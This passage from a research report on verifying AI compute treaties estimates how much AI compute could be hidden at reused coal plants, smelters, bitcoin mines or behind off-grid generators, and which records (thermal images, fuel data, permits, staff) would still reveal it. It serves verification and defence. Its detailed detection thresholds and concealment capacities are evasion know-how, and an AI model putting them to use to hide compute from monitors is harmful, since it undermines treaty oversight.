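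Waiting times are easier to compare than order values. RMI, an American energy research organization, cites a €131 billion backlog at Siemens, but Siemens Energy makes transformers and other grid equipment as well as turbines. An engine order would probably give less warning than a transformer order. If engines take 15 to 24 months to arrive and the building takes two years, a developer can order engines at about the time construction starts, when the site may already be visible in satellite images. The difference is uncertain, though, because *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the same range of one to three years for engines and large transformers.

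The orders should be easy to notice. Jenbacher's owner, INNIO, called a 2.3 GW order for Oracle's Texas data centers its largest ever, and it equals about two-thirds of what the company could make in 2025. A monitor could cover almost the entire fuel-cell route by reading Bloom's order book. Bloom had 3.8 GW of data center orders and planned to be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Off-grid plants also buy less familiar equipment, such as synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that steady the voltage and supply current during faults. ABB is supplying 35 of them to VoltaGrid, the company behind Frontier's power plant.

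Engine orders are a poor guide to a cluster's size. Frontier's engines total 2.58 GW for 1.4 GW of computers, because the plant has to cover cooling on the hottest days and keep spares. Assuming that all the capacity went to chips would overestimate the computing equipment by more than 80%.

It can also be hard to tell where the generators will go. Companies such as VoltaGrid buy engines and sell the electricity, so the manufacturer may never learn which data center the engines will supply. Oilfield companies already own similar machines, and S&P Global reports that they are moving small turbines and engines across Texas to data centers. Some buyers order turbines before they have a site and resell their places in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one that sold for 16% more than the original price.

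Tracking is possible despite these complications if SemiAnalysis describes its own product accurately. The company says it links firm orders from more than 30 manufacturers to individual projects, without any legal power to demand records. A treaty body with that power should be able to track new equipment better, but it would also need to follow rented and resold generators after they left the factory.

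## How much compute could be sited this way

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much AI compute could run without new high-voltage transformers. The closest studies estimate power rather than compute. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assesses the power available at 17 US Department of Energy sites, two private centers and three retired plants, and finds moderate potential at most of them. RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* names the Rockport plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for expanding the grid's supply, with an estimated 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030. That figure is for power supplied to the grid, so it doesn't show how much power a cluster at Rockport could draw through existing transformers.

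The totals below are therefore rough, original estimates, made by multiplying the known stock of each kind of site by an assumed share that a cluster could use. Nobody has measured those shares, so each has a low, middle and high value.

### From transformer ratings to chips

The number of chips that a substation can supply is:

chips = MVA × power factor × usable share / (PUE × power per chip)

The usable share is what remains after allowing for spares, missing or worn-out equipment, and limits on what the grid can deliver. The PUE accounts for cooling and losses, and the power per chip includes the chip's share of its server.

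Take a substation with two 150 MVA transformers, one of them a spare, so that the usable share is 50%:

- power reaching the site: 300 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 142 MW;
- power for computing equipment, at a PUE of 1.2: about 119 MW;
- chips, at 1.3 kW per H100: about 91,000.

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Cooling and losses raise this to 1.56 kW of site power per chip. This is more cautious than the 1.2 kW implied by Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW for 5,000 chips, and it gives 23% fewer chips for the same site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1.4 kW for an H100, which falls between the two.

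An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs typically achieve well under half of that, so the calculation assumes 40%. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform:

91,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations

The result would roughly double with 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* says most of the largest training runs now use.

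Newer chips draw more power each but do more with it. To compare them, Epoch AI converts each chip's peak 8-bit speed into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists two useful cases from autumn 2026. Meta's data center in Aiken has 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 129 MW of computing equipment, equal to 147,000 H100s. Lake Mariner, the campus at a closed coal plant in New York, has 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips in 210 MW, equal to 293,000. For Chinese chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. At the same ratios, the two-transformer substation could supply:

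| Chip | Power per H100-equivalent | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.30 kW | 91,000 | 91,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.88 kW | 54,000 | 135,000 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.72 kW | 71,000 | 166,000 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 2.10 kW | 79,000 | 57,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The choice of chip changes the estimate by a factor of almost three. PUE has a much smaller effect. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for other owners, and using 1.4 instead of 1.2 would reduce the estimate in every row by about 14%.

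### The United States

A tap at generator voltage is the main way to avoid new high-voltage transformers at a working plant, and Greenidge's 50 MW mine is the only documented example. The low case counts only Greenidge. The country has hundreds of gas, coal and hydroelectric units of about the same size, so the middle case assumes 10 such taps and the high case assumes 50. Susquehanna doesn't count because Talen ordered new substations for it.

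**Retired plants.** The stock is the 70 GW of closed coal capacity that Enverus considers convertible, and the usable share is the product of three guesses:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working transformers are still on site | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The grid can supply the load, and no new generator needs the connection | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Capacity left after keeping a spare | 50% | 50% | 100% |
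| Usable share | 0.5% | 3.1% | 25% |

Even the low case of 350 MW may be too high for step-up transformers, since no known project runs one in reverse to supply a data center. But start-up transformers alone could provide that much, which is less than a fifth of the roughly 2 GW that closed plants might once have had the right to draw for startup.

The eight closed American smelters together drew about 3.2 GW. The low case counts only Massena East, at 150 MW, because a bitcoin miner has already used its substation. The middle case adds New Madrid and Intalco at half their former demand, and the high case counts that demand in full. All three cases exclude Hawesville because TeraWulf is building a new substation there.

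**Bitcoin mines.** The federal count found 10,275 MW of mining capacity, or about 10 GW after removing the mines at power plants. In the middle case, AI developers could take over sites with 60% of this capacity and would keep a third of the transformer capacity there as spares, which leaves 40% usable. In the low case, 30% is available and developers keep half of it as spares. In the high case, 80% is available and developers keep no spares.

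| Class | Stock | Usable share (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating plants | No fixed total | 1, 10 or 50 taps of 50 MW | 0.05 GW | 0.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Retired coal plants | 70 GW | 0.5%, 3.1%, 25% | 0.35 GW | 2.2 GW | 17.5 GW |
| Smelters | 3.2 GW | 5%, 20%, 35% | 0.15 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Bitcoin mines | 10 GW | 15%, 40%, 80% | 1.5 GW | 4.0 GW | 8.0 GW |
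| **Total** | | | **2.1 GW** | **7.3 GW** | **29 GW** |
| H100s | | | 1.3 million | 4.7 million | 19 million |
| H100-equivalents, using B300s | | | 1.9 million | 6.9 million | 28 million |

The middle case is the most useful of the three, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The high case depends on many favorable guesses all being right. Its clusters at retired plants alone would draw 17.5 GW that the grid does not supply to those sites today, about as much dependable capacity as SemiAnalysis expects the whole US grid to gain in a year.

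To see which assumption matters most, one can start from the middle total of 7.3 GW and change one class at a time:

| Class changed | Total with its low value | Total with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Retired coal plants | 5.5 GW | 22.6 GW |
| Bitcoin mines | 4.8 GW | 11.3 GW |
| Operating plants | 6.9 GW | 9.3 GW |
| Smelters | 6.9 GW | 7.8 GW |

Uncertainty about the share of retired coal plants that are usable affects the total most, almost entirely by raising it. A monitor could resolve much of this uncertainty by checking which transformers remain at each of the roughly 100 sites.

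Bitcoin mines make up more than half of the middle case, but they are the easiest class to trace, through the mining companies' past transformer orders. Without the mines, the middle case falls to 3.3 GW.

The totals leave out closed steel mills, paper mills and coal mines, which have no published inventory and mostly had small power supplies. They also leave out spare capacity at working utility substations. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia and several partners plan to test roughly 25 small data centers beside American substations, shifting computing work to whichever have spare power. If each drew 10 MW, the 25 would add 0.25 GW. Many more small sites like these could exist.

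### On-site generation

On-site generation has no fixed number of sites, because developers can build it wherever there is fuel and land. It is limited by how quickly factories can make engines, small turbines and fuel cells. That limit is a rate, so it can't be added to the total above, which is a fixed amount.

Holbrook and colleagues forecast that 3 GW of computing equipment will run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. If all of it were B300s, that would be 3.4 million H100-equivalents. A quarter of that capacity staying at medium voltage would be about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, half would be 1.7 million, and three-quarters would be 2.6 million.

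Firm orders for behind-the-meter AI power total 75 GW. Once installed, that capacity would support about 41 GW of computing equipment at the Frontier campus's ratio of computing load to engine capacity. If half of it stayed at medium voltage, that half could provide 23 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the middle case for existing sites. Some buyers will cancel, and the large turbines on order need high-voltage transformers. Still, within a few years on-site generation will probably matter more than reusing old substations.

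### China

The Chinese estimate is much weaker because no one has published a total for idle industrial load. The best starting point is China Hongqiao's plan to move 2 million tons of aluminum capacity out of Shandong, which would free about 3.1 GW. Applying the usable shares for American smelters gives estimates of 0.15, 0.6 and 1.1 GW.

A government that wanted to hide a cluster could also close factories that are still running. China caps its aluminum capacity at about 45 million tons a year. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per ton, producing that much would draw about 69 GW. The middle case assumes that the government closes 2% of this capacity, and the high case assumes 10%. Both cases also assume that half the power reaches the smelters through ordinary step-down transformers, which a data center could use.

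| Source | Load | Usable share (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity moved out of Shandong | 3.1 GW | 5%, 20%, 35% | 0.15 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Working smelters | 69 GW | 0%, 1%, 5% | 0 | 0.7 GW | 3.5 GW |
| **Total** | | | **0.15 GW** | **1.3 GW** | **4.6 GW** |
| H100-equivalents, Huawei chips | | | 60,000 | 500,000 | 1.8 million |
| H100-equivalents, B300s | | | 140,000 | 1.2 million | 4.4 million |

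These totals probably undercount the available sites, because they leave out retired Chinese power plants and the bitcoin mines that closed after the 2021 ban. Nothing physical prevents the government from closing more than a tenth of its smelters either, although aluminum users would notice.

### Compared with the largest clusters

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, with 15.7 GW of computing equipment and 20.4 GW of total capacity. The middle case for the United States equals about a third of that total capacity.

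The total can be large even if no single site could hold a leading cluster. The next table compares the five largest clusters of late 2026, by H100-equivalents, with the largest clusters that single reused sites could support. The figures for reused sites assume B300s and a PUE of 1.2.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
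| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| *Coal unit's 800 MVA transformer, in reverse, no spare* | 633 MW | 722,000 |
| *Childress bitcoin mine, all 750 MW* | 625 MW | 712,000 |
| *Intalco smelter, at its former demand* | 412 MW | 470,000 |
| *Two 150 MVA transformers, one a spare* | 119 MW | 135,000 |
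| *Generator tap the size of Greenidge's* | 42 MW | 47,000 |

The largest plausible reused site could therefore hold a cluster about half the size of Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. The Intalco figure may be a more realistic ceiling, because it doesn't rely on running a transformer in reverse or converting an entire mine without spares. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the cluster had 239 MW of computing equipment in January 2026 and 490 MW in April. The Intalco smelter's old supply could have powered the cluster in January but not in April.

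Developers are already running clusters of this general size at old industrial sites, though perhaps with some new transformers. Epoch AI estimates that Core Scientific's former mine in Denton, Texas, held about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* projects 1,046,000 H100-equivalents from 436 MW at Lake Mariner, a larger site. That would be more than twice the computing capacity per megawatt of B300s, presumably because newer chips will fill the remaining buildings.

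On-site generation may be able to support more compute. The developer of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the Mississippi border to power the site quickly, but it is unclear whether their output reaches the computers at medium or high voltage.

Reused sites are falling behind the leading clusters. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). An old substation's power capacity is fixed, so its cluster can improve only through more efficient chips. Computing performance per watt rose about 1.34 times a year in the systems studied in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If both trends lasted two more years, a reused site's computing capacity would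 grow by 80% but fall to about a sixth of its present size relative to the largest data center.

### Compared with thresholds in proposed agreements

Absolute capacity matters for an agreement with a fixed threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Scher and colleagues' treaty on superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow runs up to 10^27. Both would also limit a system's speed, to 10^19 operations per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*.

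The table shows what a violator would need to cross each line, using H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and, for the training limits, a 90-day run at 40% utilization:

| Prohibited above | Proposal | H100s needed | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues | 325 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,250 | 5 MW |
| 10^27 operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 325,000 | 510 MW |
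| 10^19 operations per second | Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 MW |
| 10^20 operations per second | Aguirre | 101,000 | 160 MW |

A developer could exceed three of these five limits with an ordinary medium-voltage supply. Breaking the agreements that set them would not require a high-voltage transformer, new or old, so tracking transformer orders would miss the smallest violations even if no substation were reused. The proposals' lower thresholds, above which a developer would need a license or have to accept monitoring, are even further from requiring such a transformer, and the highest of them for training is 10^25 operations.

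Reused sites make a difference at the two highest thresholds. A cluster at the two-transformer substation would take 320 days to perform 10^27 operations with H100s, or about 215 with B300s. It would pass the 10^24 threshold in less than eight hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, its peak speed is just under Aguirre's limit with H100s and a third above it with B300s. If speed were measured in 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster would exceed the limit with either chip.

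A violator could also combine sites, so total capacity matters as well as the size of the largest site. Three substations like the example, filled with B300s, could together perform 10^27 operations in 90 days. So could 65 medium-voltage sites with 5,000 H100s each, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example of distributed training. Training across distant sites usually wastes some computing time, so the actual number of sites needed would be higher.

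### Whether sites or chips run out first

A site is useful to a violator only if there are undeclared chips to put in it. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI had not linked to an owner, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

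These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because the worldwide total behind them, 20.2 million, is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A million H100s would need 1.56 GW of site power, and the same computing capacity in B300s would need 1.05 GW. Both fit within the American low case of 2.1 GW, and the middle case is more than four times what the H100s would need. A million physical B300s would need about 2.7 GW, which is more than the low case but well within the middle case.

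Chips are therefore the tighter limit in the United States, by a wide margin unless the low case is right. The real margin is probably larger, because the unaccounted-for chips are likely to have many owners, and a violator would have to gather them without attracting attention. Money is also a limit. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion in servers and networking per gigawatt of computing equipment, filling the middle-case sites would cost almost $160 billion.

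The comparison is closer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing capacity. At the H100's power use, the median would need about 1 GW and the upper estimate 2.5 GW. The middle case for site capacity, 1.3 GW, could power the median but not the upper estimate. Since the site total leaves out whole classes of sites, chips are probably the tighter limit in China too.

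Chips smuggled on a smaller scale would need few sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $26 billion per gigawatt, those chips would need about 115 MW, almost exactly what the two-transformer substation can supply.

Growth in the number of chips is one of two things that could make sites the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate and 5% of it remained unaccounted for, the missing chips would amount to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If they were B300s, they would need about 2.6 GW, which is more than the low case could supply but well within the middle case. A second year of growth at that rate would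 raise the need to 6.6 GW, close to what the middle case could supply, or somewhat less if the chips were more efficient.

The other is a government that moves chips it has already declared. It would have far more than a million to choose from, especially in the United States, where 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up. Finding enough power could then be harder than finding chips, although inspectors at the declared data centers would have a good chance of noticing the empty racks.

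## Which other records would still show the cluster

When a cluster reuses old equipment or makes its own power, a monitor mainly loses time. An order for a new transformer can come more than two years before the cluster runs, while most other evidence appears only when work starts at the site, or later. How useful that evidence is depends on the site. The table compares it with what a monitor would have at a new data center that draws power from the grid:

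| Evidence | Closed plant, factory or mine | Working plant or factory | New site with its own generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Weaker if the cluster uses old buildings | Weaker | About the same |
| Thermal images | Stronger, because the site should be cold | Weaker, because the site is already hot | Stronger |
| Grid power data | Stronger, because the site should draw little | Weaker | None |
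| Fuel data | Little use | Stronger at power plants that burn fuel | Stronger |
| Permits and grid filings | Often stronger | Mixed | Mainly air permits |
| Orders for switchgear and cooling | About the same | About the same | About the same, plus generators |
| Staff and neighbors | Stronger | Stronger | About the same |

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. At an old industrial site, the substation is little evidence of a data center because it was there before. The generators may be missing, as most of them will be at Hawesville, which leaves the cooling equipment as the feature to look for.

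The best evidence on automated recognition comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With only four small sites, the true miss rate for sites of that size could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites or the false alarm rate. If there were 30 larger sites, finding them all would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost one in ten.

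They attribute the pattern to cooling. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, so its cooling equipment no longer distinguishes it from those buildings.

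That clue is weaker at old industrial sites, where buildings are often huge and may already have cooling towers. The published results do not separate converted factories from purpose-built data centers, so a monitor should not assume that the classifier's perfect score above 10 MW would hold there.

Whether cooling equipment reveals a cluster depends largely on how much cooling the old site needed. An appliance factory doesn't need hundreds of megawatts of cooling, so xAI had to add it in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists identified cooling towers and rows of chillers outside the building in an image from October 2025. Estimates based on that equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. The cluster was easy to recognize, but the analysts already knew where it was.

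A cluster is harder to detect at a coal plant. At 36% efficiency, a 700 MW unit gives off about 1,240 MW of waste heat, roughly 1,000 MW of it through its cooling water. If the cooling towers survive the plant's closure, they could in principle serve a large data center, and a monitor would see no new towers. But the old towers would be warm again. Because nearly all the power a data center uses becomes heat, a thermal image of a supposedly closed site should show any cluster large enough to matter here. While the coal unit is running, a 100 MW data center would add only about 10% to the heat in the cooling water, which a monitor could easily mistake for a change in the plant's output.

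Companies that sell thermal images report some useful results, though they have an interest in making the method look good. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center hall with a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units were on the roof but uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* reports that the company's satellite images show which substation units at a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, are carrying load. This is physically plausible, because a heavily loaded transformer can run tens of degrees warmer than the air. If the method works reliably, a monitor could check whether an old transformer is in use without entering the site.

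Ordinary satellite images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or tracking their operation, because little changes outside once a building is finished. A developer who fills an existing building skips the land clearing, foundations and steel frame that analysts normally look for. A developer who takes over only the grid connection and builds new halls, as TeraWulf is doing at Hawesville, does as much visible construction as one starting on an empty site.

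In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) also find that imagery works best during construction and maintenance. They think underwater sites are a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground sites or data centers disguised as ordinary industry. Old factories and power plants would therefore deserve more of a monitor's attention than the seabed.

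### What open sources have found so far

Epoch AI's survey shows how quickly a small research group can locate large data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity by September 2026. On December 3 the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten used the 15% figure in July, so their account understates what open sources can now find.

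However, the survey is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden cluster. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies them in satellite images. A secret cluster would not be announced. Coverage is also uneven. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

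Epoch AI expects to miss more sites below 100 MW, which would include a tap like Greenidge's and many bitcoin mines. Some larger buildings are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### How small a cluster a monitor could find

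Koopmanschap and Barten combine the evidence into what they call breaking points, the sizes at which a method stops working. They expect a monitor to find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if operators aren't trying to hide them. If operators are, they think a monitor cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure depends on Clymer's analysis alone, and that the effects of concealment are very uncertain.

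The next table compares these ranges with the sites in the previous section, assuming Nvidia B300 chips and a PUE of 1.2:

| H100-equivalents | Site power | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment | Sites of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | Below 11 MW | Hard to find even without concealment | An ordinary medium-voltage connection |
| 10,000–100,000 | 11–106 MW | Mostly detectable, but not if well hidden | A Greenidge-sized tap, a 50 MVA start-up transformer, an average bitcoin mine |
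| Above 100,000 | Above 106 MW | Difficult to hide | Two 150 MVA transformers with one as a spare, the Intalco smelter, a large coal unit |

A missing transformer order matters most in the middle row, between 11 and 106 MW. A new grid-connected site of that size would often need at least one high-voltage transformer, and the order could help a monitor who had little other evidence. Smaller clusters would not need a high-voltage transformer anyway, and other methods have a good chance of finding larger ones.

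The detection thresholds, measured in computing power, will also rise as chips improve. A classifier that works above 10 MW detects a certain amount of cooling, regardless of how powerful the chips are. If performance per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the smallest cluster a monitor could expect to find will grow from 10,000 to around 25,000 H100-equivalents in two years.

### Power and fuel data

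A data center can show up in utility records because it draws a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw loads like this. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and such industrial customers make the list of candidates much longer.

It is easy to notice when the load at a closed smelter returns after years near zero. It is much harder to tell when a working smelter or cryptocurrency mine has diverted part of its power to AI chips, because the monthly total may barely change. But many miners switch off when electricity is expensive, and an AI data center usually would not, so a mine that stopped responding to prices would be worth a visit.

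A meter that takes readings more often could better distinguish training from running AI models for users. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a facility's power supply and an algorithm that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With at least two readings a second, the algorithm detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was running AI models for users instead. Against the most effective hiding method they tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day.

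Those results come from simulated power, not from a real data center. The standard simulation also assumes that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths the power, but some real sites have batteries that do. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. Even so, a fast meter at every working smelter and mine might be a cheap alternative to frequent inspections. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow because they only record totals every 15 minutes or every hour.

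The load of a cluster behind a power plant's meter can be missing from grid data entirely, because the grid operator's meter records only the power that leaves the plant. PPL Electric Utilities told federal regulators that the data center load at Susquehanna was "previously invisible" to it.

A monitor could find such a load by comparing the plant's fuel use with its net output:

on-site load = fuel energy × efficiency − the plant's own use − power sent to the grid

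Suppose a gas plant burns fuel at a rate of 1,000 MW and converts 50% of it to electricity. It generates 500 MW and uses 10 MW to run itself, so it should send out 490 MW. If the grid's meter shows 390 MW, something else on the site is using 100 MW. An error of one percentage point in the efficiency would change this result by 10 MW, so the method could reveal a 100 MW cluster but probably not a 10 MW one. Efficiency also varies with the weather and the plant's output, so it is best to compare the plant with its own past performance.

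In the United States, large fossil-fuel units already report their hourly fuel use and total generation to the Environmental Protection Agency. A monitor would also need the grid operator's meter readings, which are often confidential. The plant's own reports of net generation may not be enough, because they can include power sold to a neighbor.

Operators refuel reactors only every year or two, so a reactor's output to the grid needs to be compared with its power level, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes daily. At full power, Susquehanna's Unit 1 can produce 1,260 MW, so a data center using 148 MW would leave 12% of its output missing from the grid. Warmer cooling water in summer can reduce a reactor's output by a few percent, enough to obscure a 20 MW load.

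Off-grid clusters leave no grid data, but most need a lot of fuel. Gas engines that supply 100 MW at 45% efficiency burn about 17.5 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes with gas service. The pipeline company would have to arrange and measure that supply. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitors watch off-grid generation as well as the grid. They note that military reactors are an exception, because they can go years without refueling and, on some aircraft carriers, can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

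Estimates of a cluster's capacity from power or fuel data will usually be too low. Epoch AI finds that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so an on-site load of 70 MW could come from a cluster with 90 to 115 MW of capacity.

### Permits, filings and other orders

PPL could not see the load in its power data, but it noted in the same submission that the industry had received public notice in February 2023 of the plan to connect the reactors to large data centers. A monitor would therefore have learned about the load sooner from regulatory filings than from meter data.

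Reusing a connection often creates more of these documents. The owner may have to transfer interconnection rights, sign a new electricity contract or explain the change to a regulator. At Hawesville, those filings listed the size of the load, the voltage, the number of new circuit breakers and the planned start date. A building permit for an existing factory may reveal less than one for a new data center, because the owner has less to build.

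Air permits are the most useful filings for off-grid sites. Epoch AI finds that applications for backup generators or gas turbines often include the number of units, the address, the owner and blueprints. The applications show what a company asked for, which may differ from what it installs, as with xAI's turbines in Memphis.

The right document can be hard to find. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has downloadable public queues for power plants but not for data center projects. Developers often file under the names of little-known holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. With a list of old industrial sites, a monitor could search by address instead of by company. If a country does not publish such documents, its government would have to provide them under the agreement, and it could leave some out to hide a cluster.

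A reused site still needs new switchgear and cooling, and records of those orders would partly make up for the missing transformer order. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 28,000 tons of refrigeration capacity, or around 70 chillers of 400 tons each. Hospitals and office towers also buy chillers, but rarely that many for one site. A site with large cooling towers would need fewer units. Epoch AI estimates that seven towers at a Google site in Omaha can remove about 210 MW, so four would be enough for 100 MW. Orders for liquid-cooling equipment for server racks would point more specifically to computing, because the equipment has few other customers.

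These orders give less warning. The average wait for switchgear is 44 weeks, so a developer building from scratch over two years could order it more than a year after construction started. A conversion can be much quicker, and on xAI's four-month schedule in Memphis, a developer facing the average wait would have to order switchgear about six months before starting work. Switchgear orders are therefore most useful where satellites would give a monitor the least time.

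### Staff, neighbors and whistleblowers

Reusing a site probably strengthens the evidence from people more than any other kind. Few of the people who know the site chose to join a secret project. They include former employees, grid company staff who know its substation, contractors who assessed or removed its equipment, and neighbors who know what it used to sound like. At a working power plant, they also include the operators, who have to account for a large new load every day.

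Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, with precedents in other fields. They consider the programs' effect uncertain, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The success of interviews depends on the same factors and on how well people can lie. Scher and Thiergart think monitors could have human intelligence methods ready in less than a year.

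Large clusters also need people on site. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 91,000 H100s would have about 43 a day. Software can handle some of them, but others require a technician to replace a part or reconnect a cable. A cluster of a few thousand chips needs far fewer staff, so this evidence, like the others, is weaker for smaller clusters.

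### Watching every existing site

Reused sites are arguably less of a problem for monitoring than they seem. A cluster on a new site could be built almost anywhere, but old high-voltage sites are in fixed locations, and governments and companies have already listed many of them. A monitor could watch them all without needing a transformer order to know where to look.

Satellite monitoring and inspections would both be manageable for the main American classes of site. About 100 retired coal sites, eight smelters and 137 cryptocurrency mines make 245 places. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial satellite images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Monthly images of four square kilometers at each site would cover 11,760 square kilometers a year and cost about $180,000 at the lower price or $3.5 million at $300. Inspecting every site twice a year would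 take 490 visits, or five teams making about two visits a week each.

A short list also limits false alarms. If 1% of innocent sites looked suspicious each month, 245 sites would produce two or three alarms, which inspectors could investigate. The United States has tens of thousands of substations, and at the same rate, 50,000 of them would produce 500 alarms a month.

The argument is weaker for sites that are still in use. Hundreds of gas, coal and hydroelectric units could supply a cluster of tens of megawatts, and each would be hot, busy and connected to the grid even without one. Images would not show whether a cluster was there, so a monitor would need the fuel comparison, a fast meter or an inspection. China has many more working smelters and power plants than closed ones, and an outside monitor could visit them only with the government's consent. Satellites don't need that consent,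 but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the country's airspace and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation.

Combining methods helps because they fail for different reasons. A data center that looks like an ordinary factory from above may still draw far more power than a factory would. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that one covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places, and a government that controls the site, the utility and the permits could weaken several methods at once.

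### A register of transformers and substations

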